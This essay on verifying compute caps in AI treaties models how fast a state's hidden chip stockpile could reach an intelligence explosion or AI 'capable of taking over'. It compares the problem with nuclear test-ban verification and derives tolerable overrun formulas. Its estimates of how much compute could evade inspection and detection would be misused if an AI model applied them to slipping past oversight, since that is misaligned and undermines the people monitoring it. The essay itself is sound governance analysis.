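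The middle column uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so each improvement helps produce the next. The estimate is reported in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), a critique by the research organisation Forethought. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, e is about 0.7. The estimate is for compute growing beyond today's amounts, so applying it to a project with a two-hundredth of the compute means extrapolating in the other direction.

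Tadepalli's formula has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, so e would be lower, at 0.45, if the hidden project had as many good researchers as its rival. With 0.5 percent of the compute, it would then work at 9 percent of the rival's speed. But a secret project can't recruit openly. If it had only a tenth of the researchers, its speed would fall to 0.1^0.55 × 0.005^0.45, or 2.6 percent of the rival's, almost the same as in the column for e = 0.7.

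The result changes again if AI systems do all the research. A project with 0.5 percent of the compute then has 0.5 percent of the labour too. The two exponents then add up to 1, and the project works at 0.5 percent of the rival's speed. On this model, automation makes everyone's research faster but leaves a project with few chips further behind. (All of these figures are the author's calculations.)

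The value of f needs as much care as the value of e, because f compares the hidden project with a particular rival, whereas inspectors would normally state their error as a share of the world's chips. Much of the world's stock serves users rather than research, and competing companies split the rest. A hidden project with 0.5 percent of all chips might therefore have several percent as many chips as the largest laboratory uses for research.

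### The estimate in Plan A

The most detailed published estimate of what a state could hide comes from Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything. They locate the world's chips, gather them in data centres that both sides inspect, and let AI advance slowly until 2040. *AI 2040* calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but its account of what would follow from the deal is meant as a forecast.

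The supplement on covert projects to the AI 2040 plan estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That range is an 80 percent interval. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States carries out the plan competently. Brendan Halstead led the modelling, according to Hamamoto (2026), *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the plan.

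The median is about 0.5 percent of world compute, or 1.5 million H100e. By the arithmetic above, that many chips could perform a 10^24 FLOP run in under half an hour. Even the bottom of the interval, 0.1 percent, would be 200,000 to 300,000 H100e, depending on the size of the world stock. Plan A can tolerate that much hidden compute because it does not rely on a low cap on run size to keep a hidden project weak.

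Hamamoto describes how governments reach a similar figure in the main scenario. In the first year, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declare their purchases. By the end of that year, governments have accounted for the chips of every company with more than 0.001 percent of world compute, which is about 2,800 H100e and costs roughly $18 million. About 1 percent of the chips sold cannot be traced to a destination. Half of those later turn up in data centres that analysts find in satellite images. To find the remaining 0.5 percent, both governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

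A company just below the 2,800 H100e line could still perform a 10^24 FLOP run in about ten days (author's calculation).

A more widely circulated figure comes from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario. The post says that the team expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. That leaves 1.5 percent hidden, slightly above the top of the supplement's 80 percent interval. In the main text, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

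Alexander also applies the 98.5 percent in two ways, once to all existing chips and once to China's chips alone. Forethought puts the split of compute before the deal at 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. With those shares, 1.5 percent of China's chips would be only 0.12 percent of the world's, while 1.5 percent of the world's chips would equal almost a fifth of China's entire stock (author's calculation). The supplement's estimate is a share of world compute, so its upper end assumes that China could divert an amount equal to more than a sixth of the chips it has. A treaty that states its counting error as a percentage therefore has to specify which total the percentage refers to.

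### Why the hidden project would be slow

In the branch of the story where China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million worldwide. About half of the world's chips do AI research, so the project has 0.5 percent of the world's research compute. That ratio is the team's main reason for expecting such a project to be slow. Astral Codex Ten reports the conclusion that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion that gave China a decisive advantage.

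The author's own rough check uses the formula f^e and is much simpler than the team's model. It also requires an estimate of how long the whole research world would take to cover the same ground if it raced. Eli Lifland, another of the plan's authors, estimates that a race would take about a year to get from AI that automates programming to AI capable of taking over, according to Hamamoto. Lifland stresses he isn't confident in the exact figure.

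With 0.5 percent of research compute, a hidden project would need 41 years for that stretch if the exponent e is 0.7, and 14 years if e is 0.5. With 1.5 percent of all chips, which is 3 percent of research compute, it would need 12 years if e is 0.7 but only six if e is 0.5. The claim that a hidden project would need more than a decade therefore depends on an exponent that nobody has measured for a project this small.

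Comparing the project with the leading laboratory gives a similar answer. In replies to readers, the team said that even a competent diversion would leave the project with about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If a single laboratory could make the necessary progress in a year, the project would need 11 years at e = 0.7, or between five and six years at e = 0.5.

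The project could be slower than this because chips wear out and a hidden project might be unable to replace them. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that most would fail after about five years of heavy use. If chips fail at a steady rate, with an average life of five years, and e is 0.7, the project could never do more than about seven years' worth of research at its starting speed. A task that needed 12 or 41 such years would never be finished (author's calculation). However, the five-year figure is one reader's impression, and a project that rested its chips or bought replacements would last longer.

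The other is the chance of discovery. The 1.5 million H100e is what China could divert at the start of the deal, before allowing for the chance that somebody later finds the project. In the story, better lie detectors and new monitoring methods make the team very confident that no hidden project exists by 2040. Even without those tools, the team thinks a project of half a million H100e would very likely be discovered, but they are less sure.

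### Algorithms leak

The formula assumes the hidden project does all its own research. That assumption is especially doubtful under Plan A, which requires companies to publish almost all AI research so that outsiders can check it. Anyone running a secret project could read the published methods. Forethought also points out that an international body would decide which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, and a state that broke the deal could adopt all the banned ones at once.

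One of the plan's authors has estimated how much of the progress made in the open a hidden project could use. He assumes that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. If the research were fully published, he assumes, two-thirds of the first half would leak, along with a tenth of the model weights, and a hidden project could use about 38 percent of all open progress. That would fall to 24 percent if only selected auditors saw the research and passed on what the public needed to know, and to 7 percent if governments kept the research as secret as they could.

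If the lawful world makes all of the progress first and 38 percent of it leaks, the hidden project has to do only the other 62 percent itself. The next table applies this to the earlier figures, for the progress that a race would make in one year. It assumes that half of the world's chips and all of the hidden ones are used for research.

| Hidden share of world chips | Years at e = 0.7 | With 38 percent leaked | Years at e = 0.5 | With 38 percent leaked |
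|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 percent (Plan A's branch) | 41 | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| 0.5 percent (the team's median) | 25 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 1.5 percent (Alexander's figure) | 12 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The author's calculations give upper estimates of how much a leak helps, because published research can take a hidden project no further than the lawful frontier, apart from the banned methods. If the lawful world pauses halfway, the project must do more of the work alone. Even so, leaks shorten the project to under a decade in four of the six cases, which makes the openness of research about as important to the hidden project as doubling or tripling its chips.

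The team wants most lawful progress to come from building more chips and as little as possible from better algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to a hidden project. Regulators would slow the search for new algorithms directly. Publication should also weaken companies' motive to find them, since competitors could copy them. According to a participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, another author, has accepted that the search must be slowed mainly by regulators rather than by this weaker motive.

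One critic in that discussion concluded that regulation would not slow progress more than twofold. He imagined regulators overwhelmed by complaints about bias, fish and foreign competitors while companies quietly copied a new technique. He would rather control chips and the factories that make them, because they are physical objects.

Forethought prefers the opposite arrangement, in which governments stop the growth of compute and let capability rise slowly through software. It concedes that software is more likely than hardware to reach hidden projects, and proposes partial remedies. Laboratories could improve their security and favour algorithms that work only at very large scale. They could also design frontier software together with its hardware, so that the software runs very inefficiently on a hidden project's chips.

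### A method that needs far less compute

The argument that a hidden project would be slow depends entirely on compute being scarce, but someone might discover a way of building AI for which half a million H100e is plenty. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if researchers kept publishing freely, they would probably find an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres would not avert disaster.

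Another reader compared the hidden project's chips with the human brain. By a common estimate, the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100. The team's median hidden project would then have the raw computing speed of 1.5 million brains. If somebody learned to use chips as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons, the project would have ample compute despite its small share of the world's chips, so the small share would not be reassuring.

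Comparisons with the brain have a long and poor record in AI forecasting. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec used one in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. The brain's speed indicates that efficient methods are possible, but not when people will find them. The team replied that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that sudden leaps using far less than frontier compute have been rare. They saw no reason for Plan A to put more effort into that search than a world without the plan would.

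A reader who sided with the plan added that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on having large amounts of compute, so discoveries made on a small cluster would be of limited help to a small project. If that is right, a hidden project would also be slower than f^e implies, because it couldn't run the large experiments that many improvements require. The 90 percent figure is the reader's estimate, and the debate depends on whether it is right.

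The objector wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research as they restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons, with Chinese officials and researchers permanently present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the efficient method as soon as either country's laboratories found it, and that either could run it in secret because both have more hidden resources than any outsider. The objector agreed that this would still probably end badly, but defended the restrictions as a way to gain time.

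Ordinary improvement causes the same problem more gradually, as Scher and colleagues also warned. Astral Codex Ten predicts that within a few decades, university-grade hardware will be enough to train a dangerous AI, and gives this as a reason to finish the slowdown before then.

### How confident the team is

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, wrote the day after publication that many of the forecasters had different intuitions about hidden projects during the writing. He still saw substantial uncertainty and thought further work could significantly improve the analysis.

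One reply to readers used the team's model to put the chance that a hidden project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent. One of the authors put the overall chance that a hidden project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20 percent. The estimates don't contradict each other because they describe somewhat different events, but neither is small for an outcome the team regards as catastrophic.

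Both authors thought it more likely that the deal would collapse or decay, and put the chance of that at about 50 percent within the first ten years or so. If a treaty has an even chance of failing for political reasons, more accurate inspections that cut the hidden share from 0.5 to 0.25 percent remove only a modest part of the total risk.

A hidden project's chance of success also depends on the date of the deal. In the scenario, the agreement comes about a year before AI can automate programming. The team considers hidden projects much more worrying if the deal comes after that point, because less research remains. In the rough check above, halving the remaining research halves the time a hidden project needs. A state that hides 0.5 percent of the world's chips could need 25 years if a race would take one more year, but about 12 if a race would take six months.

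The advantage a hidden project gains also depends on whether other developers keep advancing. The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project with 100,000 chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A, where lawful laboratories keep advancing. The same project might matter a great deal under a full shutdown, in which governments destroy chip factories and stop AI research. Its researchers could make a few years' worth of progress in each decade of stalled negotiations, until they were close to automating AI research while nobody else had advanced.

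The critic who favoured dismantling the factories was less worried about this. He thought neither Washington nor Beijing would want a secret project in a world frightened enough to destroy its own chip industry, and he put the chance that spies would find one at over 70 percent. He also argued that a government with a smarter AI would still need robots, factories and weapons to use it, and that others would notice these being built. But under Plan A the robots and data centres would already exist. A hidden project might only need to develop the better AI in secret, then seize a few percent of the lawful clusters to run it on, so it could have more compute than its hidden chips alone would provide.

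## How to decide whether an undetected violation matters

If a state secretly trains a model with 30 percent more compute than a treaty allows, the fixed-algorithm sensitivity of 0.454 implies that the model's time horizon will be about 13 percent longer (author's calculation). To decide whether they can tolerate a 30 percent accounting error, negotiators also need a standard of significance, which is a rule for how much extra capability, or how long a lead, counts as a real advantage. Governments faced the same problem when they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons, and better measurement never settled it.

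In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, studied whether the United States could check Soviet compliance with limits on nuclear tests. It concluded that deciding whether a treaty is verifiable requires first judging the treaty's value, the likelihood of cheating and the harm cheating would do. It compared this to two countries that agree to stay on their own sides of a river, which then freezes. Thin ice stands for good monitoring, deep water for a severe penalty, and whatever lies on the far bank for the reward of cheating. Even fairly weak monitoring will deter both countries if the penalty is severe and cheating gains them nothing.

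### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious events. The governments argued for years about how many visits to allow.

The National Academies' 1985 history *Nuclear Test Bans* reports that the Kennedy administration first proposed 12 to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, depending on how many seismic events remained unexplained. The Soviet Union offered three. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted what he thought was an American offer of two to four. The State Department's official history, *Summary of Print Volume VII*, reports that the misunderstanding arose in informal conversations without an interpreter.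 The American negotiator insisted that he had said eight to ten.

In January 1963, American officials told their Soviet counterparts that two or three on-site inspections a year were too few for a test ban, because the number had to give every party confidence, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22*. The United States lowered its demand to seven in February, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, but the Soviet side stayed at two or three.

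Some participants saw five inspections as the natural compromise, but neither leader proposed it. The National Academies history explains that Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress, while Khrushchev said he had used up his credit with his colleagues by offering three. He withdrew that offer in July. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work and how many automatic seismic stations to place on Soviet soil, so a deal on five might still have failed.

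Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI treaties, points out that three and seven were each a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a technical expert's figure. The early American figure had a technical basis in the count of unexplained events, but domestic politics kept the two leaders from agreeing on five.

The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Disagreement over four inspections a year therefore helped to leave underground explosions without any size limit until the 1970s. When the three governments resumed talks on a complete ban in 1977, American officials concluded that a guilty state would never admit inspectors and that its refusal would itself be evidence, so they gave up the inspection quota.

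### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield, or explosive energy, of the Hiroshima bomb. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight, his defence secretary insisted on at least 150, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). They argue that seismometers could have checked any of the three limits, and that 150 probably won because it interfered least with American weapons development. The parties also agreed to overlook one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, under what diplomats nicknamed the "whoops" clause.

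Seismologists estimate a bomb's yield from the strength of its seismic waves, which also depends on the rock. The hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs much of the energy, while the cold rock under the main Soviet site transmits it well. When the United States exploded 80 kilotons in Alaska in 1965, the formula based on Nevada gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. American analysts therefore had to correct their readings of Soviet tests without knowing the exact correction. They put the overall uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

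The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted that a test above the limit might be missed. They reasoned that repeated violations would be detected, and that a single undetected test would not give the Soviet Union an advantage comparable to the one the treaty denied it. Their argument depended far more on the military value of an undetected test than on the quality of the instruments.

The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations and said that the United States could not check the treaty adequately. Defence officials told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. They also argued that the same error had become more dangerous because most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, smaller than those of 1974, which made an illegal test at 300 to 450 kilotons more useful. This argument is serious because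 the significance of a fixed error does depend on the weapons a state wants to build. Van der Vink and Paine counter that more accurate missiles and better ways of predicting large yields from small tests had made high-yield tests less important.

The Office of Technology Assessment found the officials' use of statistics misleading. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or less. The chance that two such tests would both register that low is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000. A cheater also cannot know in advance which way a random error will fall, and a 300-kiloton test could as easily register as 600. Only a consistent error, such as a wrong correction for the rock at the test site, would help a cheater, and the two countries could remove most of it by setting off a few explosions of known size. About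 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, but so did about as many American tests when analysts applied the same method.

President Reagan wanted a new method, CORRTEX, in which inspectors lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and inspectors estimate the yield from how fast it is crushed. Officials said the method was accurate to a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismometers could do about as well once the test site had been calibrated. In a joint experiment in 1988, CORRTEX measured an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismometers had measured 140. American officials said the test had complied.

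The Senate finally consented to the treaty in September 1990, sixteen years after Nixon signed it. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration used the verification dispute to delay a complete test ban. They are not neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that had arranged its own seismic monitoring in the Soviet Union. But they quote a former Pentagon official who said that opponents of further limits regarded CORRTEX's weaknesses as virtues. Whatever the motive, Washington became less willing to tolerate error after 1974, even though seismology was improving. By 1988 most seismologists thought that newer methods would cut the uncertainty to about a factor of 1.5.

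### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

In the debate over SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, American officials used the word "adequate" for verification that was good enough. *SALT II*, a paper from the CIA's released files, says that monitors had to catch secret deployments large enough to matter strategically, early enough for the United States to protect itself. They did not have to catch every small departure from the treaty's text.

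*The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, disputed the assumption that small secret gains are irrelevant. It argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile as an example.

In the 1980s, the negotiator Paul Nitze defined verification as "effective" if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, an essay on a proposed ban on making nuclear explosive material, adds that Secretary of State James Baker later extended the definition to cover patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. As defined, "adequate" and "effective" verification are similar. Both depend on significance and time, and neither sets a numerical threshold for them.

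Baker's addition matters for compute because a state could stay slightly over a limit for years, or break several rules by a little at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) assumes that a cheater picks the one rule that is easiest to evade, and for simplicity it leaves out combinations of smaller breaches.

Ford also explains why the same violation can be trivial in one setting and grave in another. China had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons in 2009, and he thought that secretly making material for another 30, an overrun of 10 to 15 percent, would not upset the strategic balance. For a country with no weapons, material for one or two would matter a great deal. In a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, the first one would matter immediately. Similarly, the AI Futures Project considers hidden chips more dangerous during a complete shutdown than while lawful laboratories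 keep advancing.

Governments have not consistently demanded stricter checks on more dangerous weapons. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification rules of 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while START I, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored 59. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions mainly to the politics of each negotiation. They chose the weights behind the scores, but modest changes to the weights would not erase the gap between those two treaties.

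### Significant quantities and detection times

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has come closest to setting a numerical standard of significance. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian uses to bombs. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs further processing.

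The agency pairs each amount with a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium metal takes 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent reactor fuel takes one to three months, and low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months. These estimates assume that the state has already built the factories and tested everything else. The agency plans how often inspectors visit using the detection time, which is the time available to discover a step towards a bomb.

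The IAEA's significant quantities are based partly on convention, not only on physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates ranging from 1 kilogram for a skilled state making a small bomb to 6 kilograms for an unskilled state making a larger one. If the IAEA halved its plutonium figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. Moore notes that this makes any change politically charged, because the agency is chronically underfunded.

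A precise standard also doesn't help detect material that inspectors never see. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections because these concentrated on declared sites, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023). A limit on declared compute would likewise miss undeclared compute.

### Three standards for AI

A compute treaty could use any of three standards. Under a dangerous-level standard, an overrun matters if it produces a model with an ability that the parties have agreed no model should have. As with the significant quantity, the parties fix this level in advance, regardless of what anyone else has. Under a lead standard, an overrun matters if it puts the violator ahead of its rivals by more than an agreed amount or time. Under a response standard, which is Nitze's rule applied to AI, an overrun matters if the violator can profit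 from it before the other side discovers it and reacts.

The choice of standard should depend on the treaty's purpose. Nitze's rule is a poor fit for MIRI's fear of human extinction, because the rule relies on denying the cheater a benefit and a runaway AI would benefit nobody. The lead or response standard is more useful to governments that mainly fear each other.

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and a state secretly uses 1.3 × 10^24. Under the dangerous-level standard, this violation matters only if the dangerous level is at or below 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody knows what that level is. If negotiators think it lies somewhere between 10^24 and 10^26, and consider every doubling within that range equally likely to contain it, the chance that a 30 percent overrun reaches it is about 6 percent (author's calculation). They would still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable,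 and someone who expects human extinction above the dangerous level will not accept it.

Under the lead standard, rivals who obey the cap can catch up only by improving their algorithms. Catching up takes 87 days if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and 27 days if it grows 36-fold a year, the upper estimate for the 2026 trend (author's calculations). It might take years if the treaty also restricts algorithmic research, as Scher and colleagues propose. The violator's time horizon is 13 percent longer in every case. Restricting research makes the lead last longer but doesn't make it larger, so a limit set in months and a limit set in capability can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the violation matters.

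Under the response standard, the first thing to consider is the speed of the run. A thousand H100e at 40 percent utilisation take 29 days to reach the cap and about nine more to exceed it by 30 percent. Inspectors watching the cluster's records could stop the run in those nine days. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would go from the cap to 30 percent over it in about two hours. After that the state has a model it can copy, and Daley observes that finding the run at this stage gives the other side information but no warning.

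After discovering a violation, the other side could still train an equally large model or impose penalties. If it needs two months to discover the violation and respond, and the violator needs six months to turn a slightly better model into a military or economic advantage, the violator gains nothing. If discovery takes a year, the violator has the advantage before the other side can respond.

The next table combines these assumptions. It uses two months as the longest tolerable lead, which is an illustrative choice.

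| Assumptions about the 30 percent overrun | Crosses the dangerous level? | Lead of more than two months? | Profit before the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger begins at 10^25 FLOP; algorithms improve 3-fold a year; response takes two months | No | Yes (87 days) | No |
| Danger begins at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP; algorithms improve 36-fold a year; response takes two months | Yes | No (27 days) | No |
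| Danger begins at 10^25 FLOP; algorithms improve 36-fold a year; response takes a year | No | No (27 days) | Yes |

(All rows are the author's calculations and assume that the violator needs six months to profit.)

In each row, the overrun is significant under one standard and harmless under the other two. Even if inspectors measured the run perfectly, they would need to know which standard applies to decide whether the overrun matters.

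By contrast, the benefit of exceeding a national limit on research compute by 30 percent accumulates. Suppose two states have equal limits, and one secretly uses 30 percent more. If research speed grows as compute to the power 0.7, the cheater works about 20 percent faster than its rival. It is 2.4 months ahead after one year and a full year ahead after five (author's calculation). If the standard allows a lead of up to two months, the cheater would exceed it after about ten months. A tolerance for a national limit therefore has to specify how long the violation might continue. James Baker tried to address this problem with his clause on marginal violations.

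*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that monitoring and enforcement should make a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. A run that takes 29 days on a thousand H100e would then take about eight years. This is a sensible goal for large hidden projects, but it is little help in judging slight overruns at declared sites, where the violator only has to keep an approved run going a little longer.

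States will also disagree about the standard depending on their position in the race. Daley argues that two rivals can give each other warning of their training runs if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If they do, the leader has little reason to accept monitoring, and the trailing state would want a tolerance close to zero because any undetected overrun might decide the contest. He expects opponents of a compute treaty to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it, as opponents of a complete test ban did.

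### Where the nuclear analogy fails

A bomb requires a minimum amount of plutonium. Experts' estimates of that minimum differ by several kilograms, but a few grams is too little. Compute has no known equivalent. Each extra 1 percent makes a model slightly more capable, and if some abilities do appear suddenly, nobody can yet predict how much compute they need. Negotiators defining a significant quantity of compute would therefore have to choose a point on a smooth curve or guess where a sudden jump occurs.

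Chips can also be reused. Eight kilograms of plutonium is roughly enough for one or two bombs, whereas a thousand hidden H100e can perform a new 10^24 FLOP run every month until they wear out. A quantity of chips therefore can't serve as a standard unless the treaty also specifies how long the chips might run undetected.

A significant quantity for AI would go out of date within a year or two, because the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. The amount of material in a bomb of a given design does not fall this way, and the IAEA's uranium figures have not changed since 1980.

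Mauricio Baker adds that weapons material is rare and gives off radiation, and that acquiring it is the hardest step in making a bomb. Inspectors therefore have good reason to track it, and its rarity and radiation make that easier. To find hidden data centres, they have to rely on physical signs and other clues to location. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that these clues reveal most facilities down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody tries to conceal them, and become much less reliable below that. A facility of that size could reach MIRI's cap in three days, so under a low cap, facilities far too small for outsiders to find reliably could still matter.

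Additional nuclear weapons also lose their value once a state has enough to deter an attack, which is why Ford could dismiss 30 extra Chinese warheads. Nobody knows whether the same is true of a lead in AI. If AI systems took over their own improvement, a 13 percent gap that inspectors judged harmless at the time could keep growing.

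## Calculating the tolerable error: 10 percent, 30 percent, 2x and 10x

Once negotiators have chosen a standard of significance, they can convert it into a tolerable error with a short calculation. The inputs are the capability sensitivity, g, and the capability doubling time, D, which is the number of months the time horizon of the best models takes to double.

### The formula

Take a single training run and hold the algorithms fixed. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a model's time horizon (Y) is a power of its training compute (C):

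Y = constant × C^g

If k is the overrun factor, a state that breaks the cap uses k × C instead of C. Its model's horizon, compared with that of a model trained exactly at the cap, is:

(k × C)^g / C^g = k^g

Because the cap cancels out, a 30 percent overrun lengthens the horizon by the same percentage at a cap of 10^24 FLOP as at 10^26 FLOP, provided g is the same at both caps.

Suppose the treaty's standard is a capability ratio, R, so that an undetected violator's horizon may be at most R times that of a state that complies. Setting k^g equal to R and solving for k gives the tolerable overrun:

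k = R^(1/g)

If g is 0.5, the exponent is 2, and the treaty can tolerate an overrun of R squared.

A standard stated as a lead works the same way. The best models' horizon doubles every D months, so in M months it grows by a factor of 2^(M/D). Setting k^g equal to that factor gives both the lead that an overrun buys and the largest overrun that keeps the lead within M months:

M = g × D × log2(k)

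k = 2^(M/(g × D))

### What four overruns are worth

The next table applies the formula to four overruns. A sensitivity of 0.5 represents a state that enlarges one run, and 1 represents a state that raises all its research compute and keeps it high. The doubling times are 7 months, the pace from 2019 to 2025, and 3.6 months, the pace Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

| Overrun factor | Longer horizon, g = 0.5 | Months of progress, D = 7 | Months of progress, D = 3.6 | Longer horizon, g = 1 | Months of progress, D = 7 | Months of progress, D = 3.6 |
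|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 percent | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 percent | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 14 percent | 1.3 | 0.7 | 30 percent | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 41 percent | 3.5 | 1.8 | 100 percent | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 216 percent | 11.6 | 6.0 | 900 percent | 23.3 | 12.0 |

(All entries are the author's calculations from the stated values of g and D.)

At the current pace, a state that enlarges one run by 10 percent gains about a week of progress, and one that enlarges it by 30 percent gains about three weeks. Doubling the run gains nearly two months, and making it ten times as large gains half a year.

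A 41 percent longer horizon raises a model's success rate only modestly. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon is a point on a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve slopes gently. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon. Doubling its training compute would then raise its success rate on tasks as long as its old horizon from 50 percent to about 57 percent, and a tenfold increase would raise it to about 73 percent (author's calculations).

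Inspectors would struggle to detect a doubling by testing the finished model. METR estimated in January 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. A 41 percent longer horizon, 452 minutes, falls well inside that interval. Testing two models on the same tasks would give a tighter comparison, because some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both models alike, but inspectors would have no lawful version of the illegal model to test alongside it.

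### The standard matters more than the sensitivity

The next table works in the other direction, from a standard to the overrun it permits.

| Standard | Largest tolerable overrun, g = 0.5 | Largest tolerable overrun, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at most 1.1 times longer | 1.21 | 1.1 |
| Horizon at most 1.5 times longer | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Lead of at most 1 month, D = 7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Lead of at most 1 month, D = 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
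| Lead of at most 6 months, D = 7 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Lead of at most 6 months, D = 3.6 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Lead of at most 12 months, D = 7 | 11 | 3.3 |
| Lead of at most 12 months, D = 3.6 | 102 | 10 |

(All entries are the author's calculations.)

Doubling g from 0.5 to 1 lowers the tolerable overrun under the 1.5 ratio from 2.25 to 1.5. Keeping g at 0.5 but replacing the ratio with a six-month lead raises the tolerable overrun to 3.3 or 10, depending on D. So negotiators' choice of standard could change the tolerable overrun more than years of research on g would.

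Nobody has measured how long a lead must be to be decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a treaty to pause frontier AI, Gan (2026) tries leads of 6, 9, 12 and 18 months between two equally capable countries. In his illustrative example, an agreement is never sustainable if a six-month lead is decisive, but it lasts almost 23 months if a violator would need an 18-month lead. With g at 0.5 and D at 7, the four leads correspond to overruns of about 3.3, 5.9, 11 and 35 (author's calculation).

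Six months is also a generous tolerance compared with the estimated US lead over China. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. A treaty with that tolerance could therefore let the trailing country secretly erase the leader's whole advantage.

A limit in months also becomes looser as AI speeds up. Six months of progress lengthened horizons about 1.8-fold when the doubling time D was 7 months, and lengthens them 3.2-fold at the current pace. The same treaty clause would therefore permit a larger gap in capability and a three times larger overrun. Negotiators who worry about both kinds of advantage could limit both the ratio and the lead, and use whichever limit gives the smaller tolerance.

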